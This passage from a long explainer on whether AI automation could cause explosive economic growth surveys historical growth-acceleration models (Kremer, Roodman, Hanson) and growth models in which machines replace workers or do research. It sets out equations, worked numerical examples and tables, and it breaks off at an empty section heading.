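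There is no historical example of this limit disappearing. Steam engines and electric motors replaced muscle, but people still ran the machines and did the work that machines could not. Growth accounting divides past growth among its sources using the shares of income that capital and labour earned at the time, and those shares may not hold if machines start doing most of the work.

If robots could do every job in the imaginary economy, and each new robot added as much to output as the last, its 3 per cent growth would continue without new ideas or extra people. Investing half of output instead of 24 per cent would permanently raise growth to almost 12 per cent a year.

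## Growth over thousands of years

In a farming economy, unlike an industrial one, more food usually meant more people, so the workforce grew along with output. Some researchers argue that this link made growth speed up over thousands of years, and that growth could therefore speed up again. According to Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), world growth first passed roughly 0.03 per cent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 per cent around 1400 and 3 per cent in the twentieth century. The first tenfold rise took more than 6,000 years and the next about 500. Simply extending this pattern would give growth of 30 per cent a year within a few decades.

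### More people, more ideas

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) explains the acceleration with two assumptions. The first, from Thomas Malthus, is that whenever better technology raises income above a basic level, population grows until income falls back to that level. The second is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, so twice as many people have twice as many ideas. One farmer's use of an idea doesn't stop other farmers from using it, so each idea can raise output everywhere.

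With a fixed amount of land, output is:

Y = A · N^α

Y is output, A is technology and N is population. The exponent α is below one, because extra people on the same land each add less. Income per person is therefore A · N^(α−1). For that to stay constant, population must grow 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. If α is two thirds, a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports about 3 per cent more people. Technology itself grows at a rate g × N, where g is each person's contribution, so:

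growth rate of N = g · N / (1 − α)

In this equation, the growth rate of population is proportional to population, so when population doubles, its growth rate doubles too and the next doubling takes half as long. If one doubling takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500 and the one after that 250, and the whole infinite series takes 2,000 years. Population in the equation therefore reaches infinity at a definite date, which never happens with exponential growth.

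Kremer compared this prediction with population estimates going back a million years. Population grew by less than 0.001 per cent a year before 10,000 BCE, 0.04 per cent a year from then to the year 1, 0.07 per cent a year from the year 1 to 1600, and about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s. Over the whole period, annual growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people.

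Kremer also found something close to a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BCE, rising seas cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island off from one another. The model implies that larger regions, which could feed more people, should have advanced faster. By 1500 the five regions' ranking by technological development matched their ranking by land area exactly, which had a 1 in 120 chance of happening at random. The Old World had 4.85 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.026, while the last people on Flinders Island had died out. The model fits these densities less well than it fits the ranking. When Kremer set it to match the Old World, it predicted only a sixth of the actual density in the Americas. Davidson adds that Eurasia may simply have started with better plants and animals to domesticate.

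Kremer's fuller model also explains why population growth stopped accelerating. People can have only so many children, so once technology improves fast enough, population cannot keep up and income per person rises. Above a certain income, parents choose smaller families. Davidson dates this change in the richer countries to about 1880. After that, new ideas still raised output, but the extra output made people richer instead of more numerous. World population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and has since halved, according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020).

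In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues made a forecast that failed for this reason. They fitted an accelerating curve to 2,000 years of population estimates and concluded, presumably as a joke, that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. In 2025 there were a little over 8 billion people, and population growth had been slowing for more than half a century.

### Roodman's forecast of infinite output

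David Roodman, who worked with Davidson at Open Philanthropy, fitted a similar model to world output, which he considers a better guide than population to how much a society can innovate. His series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 international dollars. Simplified, the model in his technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, is:

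growth rate of Y = s · Y^B + δ + random shock

Here s measures how strongly reinvested output feeds growth, and δ accounts for things wearing out or being forgotten. The shocks stand for events such as plagues and wars, which have lasting effects because a smaller economy grows more slowly. The exponent B matters most. If B is zero, the growth rate is steady. If B is above zero, growth accelerates and output can become infinite at a finite date. When B is one, the growth rate is proportional to output, as in Kremer's population equation.

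Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by almost half. His model made infinite output practically certain, although he had hoped that adding randomness would make it only possible. The median date was 2047, with a 95 per cent range of plus or minus 16 years for the estimate of the median itself. Using the same model, Davidson put the first year of explosive growth at 2043, with an 80 per cent range of 2034 to 2065.

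The median date depends on the data, as Roodman's alternative fits show:

| Data | Median date of infinity |
|---|---|
| Output since 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 2047 |
| The same, with early figures cut by up to 63 per cent | 2050 |
| The same, with early figures raised by up to 170 per cent | 2043 |
| Output since 1 million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 2041 |
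| Output since 1 million BCE, one figure per year after 1950 | 2060 |
| Preferred series, ending in 2000 | 2031 |
| DeLong's series from 10,000 BCE, ending in 2000 | 2022 |
| Population instead of output | 2175 |

If errors in the ancient figures all go in the same direction, they barely change the date at which the model predicts infinite output. Recent data matter more. Adding the years from 2000 to 2019 delayed that date by 16 years, because growth had been slower than the model predicted.

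Roodman tested the model by fitting it only to the data before a given year and simulating many paths forward. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 per cent of the simulated paths, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile. The four data points since 1990 were all low compared with the simulated paths. He concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the earlier pattern, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than that pattern implies. The gap has since widened. On the smooth curve he drew to 2047, output would grow by almost 9 per cent in 2026, nearly three times the IMF's forecast.

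Roodman does not expect infinite output. He thinks an impossible forecast shows that a model has left out something that becomes important when growth is very fast. His equations leave out natural resources and the time new techniques take to spread. When he added resources that growth depletes to a related model, output took off and then collapsed. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than standard growth theory suggests. If the long-run pattern continues, he expects another great acceleration, most plausibly through AI, but he thinks a collapse is also possible.

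### Hanson's separate eras

The growth rate may instead have been steady for long periods and then jumped. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) fits three eras of exponential growth to DeLong's output series, which Hanson extended back to 2 million BCE. He let each transition between eras be fast or slow.

| Era | Became the largest source of growth | Doubling time | Doublings of output |
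|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 2 million BCE | 224,000 years | 8.9 |
| Farming | about 4900 BCE | 909 years | 7.6 |
| Industry | 2020 | 6.3 years | more than 9.2 |

The model's date for industry is so late because its shift from farming is very gradual. In a later post, *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson uses the simpler figures of a quarter of a million years, a thousand years and fifteen years.

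Output doubled more than a hundred times as fast in each era as in the one before. If the next era brought a similar speed-up, output would double every one to three weeks. The timing is much less certain. Hanson's estimates for the start of the next era were 1976, 1996 and about 2070, depending on what he assumed the eras had in common. To check the method, he refitted his models to data ending in 1900. The three-era model predicted that output would rise 22-fold over the twentieth century, and a simpler model that added up four exponentials predicted 35-fold. His data showed a 37-fold rise.

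The three-era model has since predicted growth poorly. It implies growth of nearly 6 per cent a year in 2020, rising towards 12 per cent, but measured growth is about 3 per cent. Hanson's data also include DeLong's allowance for new goods. Adding that allowance to measured growth would raise it by less than a percentage point.

### Weak data and a steady century

Most of these early figures are conjecture. Roodman calculated output for 10,000 BCE by multiplying an estimated 4 million people by a subsistence income of $400 per person a year. For most dates before 1500, he assumed that income rose and fell with population, so his output figures for those dates largely reflect population. He cites margins of error of 25 per cent for population in 1700, 75 per cent for the year 1 and 100 per cent for 10,000 BCE. Some figures may be much further out. Hanson used an estimate of half a million people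 for about 750,000 BCE, but Roodman found that the assumptions behind it give 9.65 million.

The researcher Ben Garfinkel argues that such data cannot show that growth accelerated smoothly. In the debate under his post *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, he reports fitting an equation like Roodman's to population before 1700. The exponent came out between about −0.2 and 0.5. This range includes zero, which means steady growth, but nearly reaches Roodman's 0.55, so the test is largely inconclusive. Garfinkel suspects that foraging, farming and industrial societies grew in different ways. He adds that American crops such as potatoes and maize, which reached the Old World after 1492, may have caused much of the population growth before 1800. Their arrival was a one-off event, so growth caused by it would not be evidence of a general law.

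Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied that growth must have sped up at some point before industrialisation. He supposed fivefold growth between the year 1 and 1700. At that pace, there would have been 13,000-fold growth in the previous 10,000 years. Kremer's figures show a smaller rise in population between the year 1 and 1700, about 3.6-fold. Even that pace would have meant growth of about 1,800-fold in the previous 10,000 years, but his figures show only about 40-fold. Christiano accepts that the result is sensitive to error. If population had only doubled between the year 1 and 1500, the same calculation would give a 100-fold rise, which is much closer to the estimates. An error of that size in the figure for the year 1 is well within the margin of error.

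Roodman accepts that growth may have accelerated in separate episodes, and that these may all be in the past. But he argues that this does not make a future jump unlikely, because if a series of ever faster eras like Hanson's continued, it would again point to infinite output. Holden Karnofsky, another Open Philanthropy colleague, makes a similar argument in *A note on historical economic growth*, but concedes that there is no strong reason to expect the eras to follow a pattern. Two changes of era, from foraging to farming and from farming to industry, are too few to estimate reliably how often such changes happen.

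The steady growth of the past century is a stronger objection, because the recent data are much better. The years since 1900 make up only 1 per cent of the time since 10,000 BCE, but they contain about a third of the doublings of output. In Roodman's model, the 36-fold rise in output since 1900 should have raised the growth rate about sevenfold, but the actual rate rose only from about 2 per cent a year before the First World War to about 3 per cent. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth fell well behind the long-run trend during the twentieth century.

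Davidson replies that 120 years of steady growth cannot rule out a change of pace, because growth has changed pace before and economists do not fully understand why it has been steady since. In many growth models, the rate stays constant only if some parameter has one exact value, and a slightly different value makes growth accelerate or fade. He would rely mostly on recent data to forecast the next few years and give the longer record more weight for later dates.

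He also argues that falling birth rates explain the century of steady growth. Growth stopped accelerating when higher output stopped leading to more people, as Kremer's mechanism implies. This answers the objection but undermines Roodman's date of 2047, because his curve would then describe a process that ended in the richer countries around 1880. Growth would accelerate again only if something else took the place of the extra people, as machines that do research might. Otherwise, slower population growth would mean fewer new researchers, and economic growth would probably slow. Davidson considers both explosive growth and stagnation plausible.

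Fitting a curve to the past 12,000 years of growth can show that a constant rate describes the period badly, and can measure how far a particular century departed from the longer pattern. But the data are too poor to tell reliably whether growth accelerated smoothly or in a few jumps, and the curve cannot show whether the cause of past acceleration still operates. The long record therefore gives reason to doubt that growth must stay near 3 per cent, but no reliable date for a change. Whether machines could restart the acceleration depends on how well they can replace people in production and research, and ancient population figures contain no evidence about that.

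## Growth models in which machines replace workers

Economists can use growth models to separate the effect of replacing workers in production from the effect of replacing researchers. In the simplest models in which machines replace production workers, technology stays fixed and output grows only because people build more machines. Such models show what would have to be true for growth to speed up, but they are not evidence that machines will be able to do the work.

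### Why growth from capital alone dies out

Robert Solow published the standard model in 1956, a year before his study of US productivity. Output depends on capital and labour:

Y = K^a · L^(1−a)

The exponent a is capital's share of income, about one third. People invest a share s of output in new capital each year, while a share d of the existing capital wears out. Capital therefore grows at this rate:

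growth rate of K = s · Y/K − d

If the workforce is fixed, diminishing returns reduce output per unit of capital (Y/K) as capital accumulates, until all investment goes into replacing worn-out machines and growth stops.

An economy again starts with capital worth three years of output and loses 5 per cent of its capital to wear each year. If people save a quarter of output, growth ends when capital is worth five years of output, and by then output has risen by just 29 per cent. Saving 60 per cent would double output, but growth would still end.

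### When machines do all the work

Now let machines do every job. Twice as many factories, with twice as many robots to run them, make twice as much, so output is proportional to capital:

Y = A · K

growth rate of Y = s · A − d

Here, A means output per unit of capital per year, not TFP. Trammell and Korinek describe it as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Because A doesn't fall as capital accumulates, growth can continue indefinitely.

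If A = 1/3, capital is worth three years of output. Suppose that 5 per cent of capital wears out each year, as before. If people save a quarter of output, the economy grows by 3.3 per cent a year, close to the recent world rate, and takes 140 years to expand a hundredfold. If they save 60 per cent, it grows by 15 per cent a year and takes 33 years. The next table gives the annual growth rate for other values of A.

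| Output per unit of capital (A) | 25% of output saved | 60% saved | All output saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 3.3% | 15% | 28% |
| 1/2 | 7.5% | 25% | 45% |
| 1 | 20% | 55% | 95% |

Lasting growth need not be fast, however. With A at one third, even an economy that consumed nothing would fall just short of explosive growth. For physical output to double every year, as Binder describes, capital would have to be far more productive.

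The value of one third is only a starting point, because today's output depends partly on people's work, and an automated economy would have to build robots to replace those people. A could be below one third if robots were expensive and well above it if they were cheap. In one of the models that Trammell and Korinek review, capital consists of ordinary equipment and robots. If capital's share of income is one third in that model, cutting the cost of robots to one eighth raises A fourfold.

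In the same model, with that one-third share, robots are worth building once capital per worker exceeds half the price of a robot that can do one worker's job. If each worker has $300,000 of equipment, a $600,000 robot breaks even. A $1 million robot would become worthwhile once equipment per worker reached $500,000. Trammell and Korinek conclude that robots need not get cheaper for full automation to happen eventually, because wages rise as equipment accumulates. But this assumes that someone can build a machine able to do all work at some price.

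### Nordhaus's model and its warning signs

Machines might also replace workers easily but imperfectly, with an elasticity of substitution above one but not infinite. Output per unit of capital then falls as machines accumulate, but towards a positive floor instead of zero. Capital accumulation alone can sustain growth only if saving still exceeds depreciation when output per unit of capital is at that floor.

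That condition can be hard to meet. If capital has a weight of one third in a production function with an elasticity of substitution of two, and the capital stock is initially worth three years of output, the floor on annual output per unit of capital is 1/27, or 3.7 per cent. With 5 per cent of capital wearing out each year, growth would die out even if people saved all their income.

In Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, growth can avoid this fate because capital itself keeps improving. "Singularity" here means a point after which growth rises rapidly. The economist William Nordhaus considers computers, software and other information capital, whose productivity rises at a fast, constant rate h:

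growth rate of Y = a · (h + s · Y/K − d) + (1 − a) · n

Here n is the growth rate of the workforce and a is again capital's share of income, which can now change. If the elasticity is below one, a shrinks towards zero and output grows only as fast as the workforce. If it is exactly one, a is constant and growth is steady. If it is above one, a rises towards one and Y/K also rises because each machine keeps getting better, so growth accelerates without limit.

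This can take decades. A working version of the article simulates an economy with a constant workforce, an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10 per cent a year. Growth becomes extreme only after about 70 years, when machines are about 790 times as productive as at the start. The growth rate passes 20 per cent a year, Nordhaus's threshold for a singularity, when capital's share of income passes about 80 per cent.

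The model implies several warning signs, which Nordhaus looked for in US data. The working version, with data up to about 2014, has these results:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What the US data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution above one | Close to one, and not reliably different from it | Ambiguous |
| Faster productivity growth | TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and was about 1 per cent a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
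| Rising share of income for capital | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital growing ever faster than output | Capital fell slowly relative to output after 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital becoming a larger part of all capital | Rising, but more than a century from dominance | Positive |
| Unmeasured gains from computers showing up as productivity in other industries | No broad rise | Negative |

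If capital's share of income kept rising at the same pace, it would reach 80 per cent in about 2100. Nordhaus calls this kind of projection "primitive", and housing or measurement errors may explain part of the rise. In the published article, he tentatively concludes that the singularity is not near and recommends the tests as an early warning.

The tests would be good at detecting a gradual approach, in which computers slowly take a larger part in production. They would be much less useful if AI suddenly became able to do many new jobs, because the elasticity estimates describe only existing machines.

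### A ceiling on the difficulty of human work

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model the spread of automation by dividing work into very small tasks and ranking them by complexity. They interpret complexity as the amount of computing a machine needs to do the task. At any time machines can do every task below some level of complexity, and that level rises exponentially, much as computing power has. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5.

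Korinek and Suh's results depend on whether the complexity of human tasks has a ceiling. If it does, machines reach it at a definite date and can then do every task. If it doesn't, some tasks will always be too complex for machines. Their case for a ceiling is that the brain has limited computing capacity. But people might reserve some tasks for humans, such as those of judges and priests, which would have the same effect as no ceiling.

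| Scenario | What happens to tasks | What happens to growth |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | No ceiling; the fraction that only people can do shrinks by 1 per cent a year | About 2 per cent a year |
| Baseline AGI | Ceiling; machines can do everything after 20 years | Rises to 18 per cent a year |
| Aggressive AGI | Ceiling; machines can do everything after five years | Rises to 18 per cent a year, but sooner |
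| Bout of automation | Machines quickly take over many tasks, but a long tail remains | Labour stops being scarce, then becomes scarce again around year 9 |

In the model's starting economy, machines can do 61 per cent of tasks. Automating all tasks at once, with no extra capital, would raise output by only 31 per cent. The rest of the expansion comes from building more machines, which a shortage of workers no longer limits.

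Labour stops being scarce before machines can do every task, because the few tasks that only people can do no longer need all the workers. The rest work on tasks that machines can also do. With the starting amount of capital, this happens when machines can do 82 per cent of tasks, and with ten units of capital per worker, at 91 per cent. In the bout-of-automation scenario, capital accumulates until machines are plentiful and the tasks that only people can do hold back output again.

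The growth rate of 18 per cent comes from the formula sA − d, where s is the share of output saved, A is output per unit of machines and d is the rate at which machines wear out. Korinek and Suh set A at 0.5 and wear at 10 per cent a year, and the people in their model respond to the high return on machines by saving 56 per cent of output. Full automation removes the limit on growth in this model, but fast growth also depends on high saving. If people saved only a quarter of output, growth would settle at 2.5 per cent a year, barely above business as usual.

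The model can also produce fast growth without a ceiling. Long-run growth then equals the rate at which human-only tasks disappear, divided by one minus the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With a rate of 1 per cent a year and an elasticity of 0.5, growth is 2 per cent, as in business as usual. If the fraction of human-only tasks shrank by 9 per cent a year instead, growth would reach the same 18 per cent, although some tasks would always need people. How fast the last tasks will be automated is much harder to predict than whether a ceiling exists, and slow progress on them would hold back total output.

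Korinek and Suh also add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals. Doubling the number of machines then no longer doubles output, so with fixed technology growth eventually ends even under full automation. How soon depends on the resource's share of income, which Trammell and Korinek put below 5 per cent for all natural resources today. If the share stays at 5 per cent in the economy that saves 60 per cent of output with A starting at one third, growth falls from about 14 per cent a year to about 10 per cent by the time output has risen a hundredfold. That rise takes about eight years longer than it would without the fixed resource. If machines cannot easily substitute for the resource, its share rises as capital accumulates and growth stops much sooner.

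### Hanson's falling computer prices

Nobody needs to invent machine intelligence on a particular date in the model that Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, published in 2001. Computers get steadily cheaper until one that can do a person's job costs less than the person. Output depends on labour, computers and other capital, with weights of 0.25, 0.02 and 0.5. The weights add up to less than one, so doubling every input less than doubles output. The steady growth rate is:

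growth rate of Y = (g + α · n + γ · p) / (1 − β − γ)

Here g is the growth rate of general technology (1 per cent a year), n is population growth (1.5 per cent) and p is the rate at which computer prices fall. The weights on labour, other capital and computers are α, β and γ. Hanson assumes that computer prices halve every two years, which is a continuous rate of about 35 per cent a year.

While people do the work, the formula gives growth of 4.3 per cent a year, and output doubles every 16 years. After the switch, investors can add workers by buying computers, so labour's weight of 0.25 moves to computers, whose price is falling fast. Growth jumps to a continuous rate of 45 per cent a year, so output doubles every 18 months and rises a hundredfold in about ten years. If people keep a weight of 0.05 because customers want some human service, output doubles every 27 months.

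The result depends almost entirely on how fast computer prices fall. If prices halved every four years instead of two, growth after the switch would be about 25 per cent a year. If prices stopped falling, growth would be about 4.3 per cent, the same as before machine intelligence. Unlike in the AK model, returns diminish, so machine workers cannot sustain growth without better technology.

Hanson assumes that the price of everything needed to replace a worker halves every two years, a fall of 29 per cent a year. That is slower than the fall in the cost of a standard computation, which Nordhaus reports averaged 53 per cent a year between 1940 and 2014. But the motors, metal and batteries in a robot need not get cheaper as fast as chips, so the assumption is more plausible for office work than for plumbing.

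Hanson describes the estimates as conservative, mainly because technology in the model does not improve faster when output grows faster. Other simplifications raise the estimates, since capital never wears out and new machines start work as soon as someone pays for them.

### Who pays for the machines

The AK formula treats the saving rate as given, but automation could change it by moving income from workers to the owners of machines. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live mainly on wages save less than those who live mainly on capital income. If workers save 10 per cent of their income and owners 40 per cent, and owners receive a third of all income, the economy saves 20 per cent. If owners receive all the income, it saves 40 per cent. With A at one third and 5 per cent of capital wearing out each year, a fully automated economy would grow by 1.7 per cent a year at the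 lower saving rate and 8.3 per cent at the higher one.

Until automation is complete, however, it may depend on workers' savings, and it could shrink those savings by lowering wages. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, call the end of this dependence "breakaway". They treat AI and robots that do people's work as "artificial labour", a separate input that earns income for its owners. Breakaway occurs when saving from the income of capital and artificial labour covers the cost of maintaining the machines and automating the next tasks.

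Breakaway could happen early, while people still earn half of all income. Suppose owners save 40 per cent of their income, ordinary capital earns a third of all income, and maintaining and extending automation costs 20 per cent of output. Owners then need half of all income to cover this cost from their savings. They reach that share once artificial labour earns a sixth of all income.

Edhan and Hellman find that automating more tasks can bring breakaway closer even when it lowers output. This can happen when there is too little artificial labour to do the tasks as well as people did, but the shift of income to owners raises their saving by more than the lost output reduces it. Breakaway is therefore a condition for automation to pay for itself and does not guarantee fast growth.

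The result relies on the strong assumption that the saving rate for each type of income is fixed. Owners may save less as they get richer or older. Trammell and Korinek point to models in which retirees, who prefer to spend now, own most of the capital. In such an economy, moving income from workers to owners could reduce total saving and so slow growth.

### Growth from data

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) presents a model in which output drives automation. When firms produce something, they also generate data about how to do the task, such as call transcripts or records of a surgeon's movements. Developers train AI on this data, which makes machines better at the task, and firms use them for it once machines are cheaper than people. More output then generates more data.

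With a fixed amount of capital, the fraction of tasks that people do falls as a power of time, which in the long run is much slower than exponential decline. For example, if the fraction is a half after ten years and then falls in inverse proportion to time, people still do 5 per cent of tasks after a century. If it halved every ten years instead, they would do 0.1 per cent.

The result changes once people can build more machines. Farboodi and colleagues prove that output then becomes infinite at a finite date, even if tasks are strong complements, extra data brings steeply diminishing returns and capital wears out quickly. Unlike in Nordhaus's model, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour never has to exceed one. Data in effect raises it by letting machines take over task after task.

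The AK formula helps to explain the acceleration. Suppose that doubling the stock of data raises A by only 7 per cent. In an economy that starts with A at one third, saves 60 per cent and loses 5 per cent of its capital a year, growth begins at 15 per cent a year. By the time the stock of data has grown a hundredfold, growth has risen to about 27 per cent. As in Kremer's population equation, the doublings get ever shorter and add up to a finite number of years. The theorem does not determine that number, which could be twenty or two hundred.

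The explosion depends on data never losing its value and on more data always making machines more productive, however much there already is. Both assumptions are doubtful. Records of how to assemble a particular car become less useful when the manufacturer changes the design, and a machine that already does a task almost perfectly has little to learn from another million examples. If A stopped rising for such reasons, a fully automated economy would grow at the steady rate of the AK model, and its output would not become infinite.

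## Growth models in which machines do research

Better technology raises the growth rate of a fully automated economy, because machines can then build new machines faster. If machines also do the research, the extra output can be used for more research, which raises output again. Whether this feedback loop strengthens or fades depends largely on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

### How research becomes growth

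Economists often describe research with an idea production function:

dA/dt = R^m · A^f

Here A is the stock of ideas, which economists measure by TFP, and dA/dt is how much it rises in a year. R is research effort, such as the number of researchers. The exponent m is usually between zero and one, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If m is one half, four times as many researchers produce only twice as many ideas. The exponent f describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. It is positive if old ideas make new ones easier to find, and negative if researchers have already made the easiest discoveries.

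Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

growth rate of A = R^m / A^(1−f)

If f is below one, A^(1−f) rises as technology improves, so a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth. Growth is steady only if R^m rises as fast as A^(1−f), which means that:

growth rate of A = m × (growth rate of R) / (1 − f)

As long as people do the research, R cannot grow faster than the population forever, because only so many people can become researchers. Long-run growth therefore depends on population growth. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth theory.

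Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated 1 − f by comparing growth in research effort with growth in productivity. With m set to one, they put it at about 3.1 for the whole US economy. On that estimate, research effort growing 4 per cent a year improves technology by only 1.3 per cent a year. Each time technology doubles, the next 1 per cent improvement takes almost nine times as much research.

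The value of 1 − f varies widely between fields. Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips every two years took 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. But density rose more than a millionfold over the same period, so 1 − f for chips is only about 0.2.

Erdil and Besiroglu argue in *Explosive growth from AI automation* that the theory fits the broad history of growth, both the long acceleration and the steadier pace since population growth slowed. The highest long-run growth rate of output, about 3 per cent a year, is also not far above the highest population growth rate. Other theories could also produce such general patterns, and Erdil and Besiroglu give some weight to explanations based on culture and institutions.

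### Paying for research out of output

If machines do the research, an economy can buy more of it. Suppose that a fixed share of output pays for research, so that R rises in proportion to Y, and that people still do some of the work of producing goods:

Y = A · K^a · L^(1−a), with L fixed

Now let technology improve by 1 per cent. Output rises by 1 per cent at once, and some of the extra output goes into new capital, which raises output further. Once capital has caught up, output is higher by 1/(1−a) per cent, or 1.5 per cent if capital's share of income is one third. Research effort rises by the same percentage. Each 1 per cent of extra research effort eventually raises technology by m/(1−f) per cent. Multiplying these effects gives the further improvement that results from the original 1 per cent:

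loop gain = m / ((1 − a)(1 − f))

The loop dies out if each round adds less than the one before (a gain below one), but growth accelerates without limit if each round adds more (a gain above one).

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, derived an equivalent condition, but Philip Trammell spotted an error in their proof. Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, published a correct proof found by OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. The proof shows that output becomes infinite at a finite date whenever the gain exceeds one. Wear on machines does not change the threshold, because wear rises only in proportion to capital and investment eventually grows faster.

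With capital's share at one third and Bloom and colleagues' estimate for 1 − f, the gain is 0.48, so a 1 per cent improvement leads to further improvements that bring the total to a limit of 1.9 per cent. The next table shows how the gain changes as machines take over more of production, with m set to one. The last column assumes that ideas get harder to find about three times as steeply as Bloom and colleagues estimated.

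| Capital's share of income (a) | Loop gain if 1 − f = 3.1 | Loop gain if 1 − f = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| 68% | 1.0 | 0.31 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| 100% | No limit | No limit |

When 1 − f is 3.1, growth explodes once capital's share exceeds about 68 per cent, the same threshold that Erdil and Besiroglu report. Under full automation, 1 − a is zero, and better technology permanently raises the growth rate of capital, not just its level. Growth then accelerates with any positive return to research, however steeply ideas get harder to find.

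A fixed resource such as land would not change this result unless it earned a large share of income. In the 95 per cent row, natural resources earn the remaining 5 per cent, and the gain is still far above one. Trammell and Korinek consider the same resource share in an economy where technology improves at a steady rate that does not depend on output. Growth then settles at 20 times that rate, or 26 per cent a year if technology improves by 1.3 per cent a year.

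The table's rows for partial automation assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly one. Aghion and colleagues show that if it is below one, growth does not explode in an economy that has automated only some of its tasks. Capital's share of income would fall as machines became plentiful, unless firms kept automating more tasks.

### What faster research adds

If technology is fixed, the fully automated economy that saves 60 per cent of its output and starts with A at one third grows by 15 per cent a year and takes 33 years to expand a hundredfold. If people instead keep technology improving at its initial rate of 1.3 per cent a year, the growth rate rises, but it takes more than 50 years to reach 35 per cent.

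If machines do the research and a fixed share of output pays for it, research effort grows with output, by about 16 per cent a year at first instead of 4 per cent, and technology improves faster and faster. With m at one and 1 − f at 3.1, output rises a hundredfold in about 20 years, by which time it is growing by about 50 per cent a year. Machine research shortens this by about 13 years in this example. Most of the difference from today's economy still comes from machines that build machines.

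Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In a "Type I" explosion the growth rate rises without bound, but output is finite at every date. In a "Type II" explosion output becomes infinite at a finite date. Steady improvement by human researchers leads to Type I in a fully automated economy, and machine research leads to Type II.

Automating research has a different effect if people still produce most goods. If research effort jumped a hundredfold in one year and then went back to growing by 4 per cent a year, technology would improve by about 70 per cent in the first year but by only about 4 per cent in the tenth, assuming m is one and 1 − f is 3.1. Over the decade it would improve 3.5-fold, which would take 98 years at the old pace.

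That is close to the "century in a decade" that MacAskill and Moorhouse predict in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They estimate that world research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the total cognitive work of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as that of people. They argue that total research effort will surge once AI does as much cognitive work as people.

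The result is sensitive to m, even though the threshold for an explosion depends only on the ratio of m to 1 − f. If m is one half, and 1 − f is also halved so that the equation still fits past growth, the same jump in research produces 58 years of progress in the decade instead of 98. There is no record of research effort rising so quickly, so any value of m for such a jump is a guess. Trammell and Korinek likewise find that automating production reliably speeds up growth, while automating research alone may or may not, depending partly on how much research can be done in parallel.

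Automation of research could also be gradual. Aghion and colleagues consider a case in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks every year, so a fixed number of researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. If the fraction is 5 per cent and the elasticity of substitution between research tasks is 0.5, effective research effort grows by 10 per cent a year. With 1 − f at 3.1, technology would improve by 3.2 per cent a year even if the number of researchers did not grow.

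This calculation holds only if the supply of research machines grows by more than 10 per cent a year, because otherwise machines run short instead of people. Computing has become cheaper fast enough to make that growth plausible for research that people do on computers, but it is much less plausible for laboratory equipment.

### Erdil and Besiroglu's review

Erdil and Besiroglu give three arguments for explosive growth. First, higher output supports more research, which raises output further. Second, AI workers could multiply much faster than people, which could speed up growth even without new technology. Third, automating many tasks within a few years could push growth above 30 per cent a year, at least temporarily.

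They turn the argument about AI workers into a condition on price. Using the size of the US capital stock and workforce, they calculate that growth exceeds 30 per cent a year if:

cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

Here s is the share of output that people save. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that computing hardware to match a human brain cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices, so a saving rate of 20 per cent would be enough. If machines wore out at about 30 per cent a year, the required rate would double to 40 per cent, which some East Asian countries have reached.

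Physical work makes the condition much harder to meet. Industrial robots cost roughly $100,000 each, and if every AI worker needed one, the economy would have to save 83 per cent of its output. Erdil and Besiroglu expect robots to get cheaper as factories make more of them, but do not estimate by how much. The brain comparison is also uncertain because it assumes that software can use computing power as efficiently as the brain does.

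They then assess nine counterarguments, including regulation, slow automation, shortages of land or energy, people's preference for things made by other people, and the difficulty of making AI systems do what their developers intend. They think most of these are unlikely to decide the outcome, often because the people who raise them do not work out how much growth the obstacle would still allow. For example, a shortage that eventually stops growth may do so only after a hundredfold expansion.

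Erdil and Besiroglu take regulation more seriously. It could keep growth below the explosive threshold, but governments around the world would have to cooperate for a long time while the cost of training AI kept falling. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth before 2100 at about even, based on judgement rather than a model. They also warn that their models describe conditions nobody has observed.

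### Feedback between kinds of research

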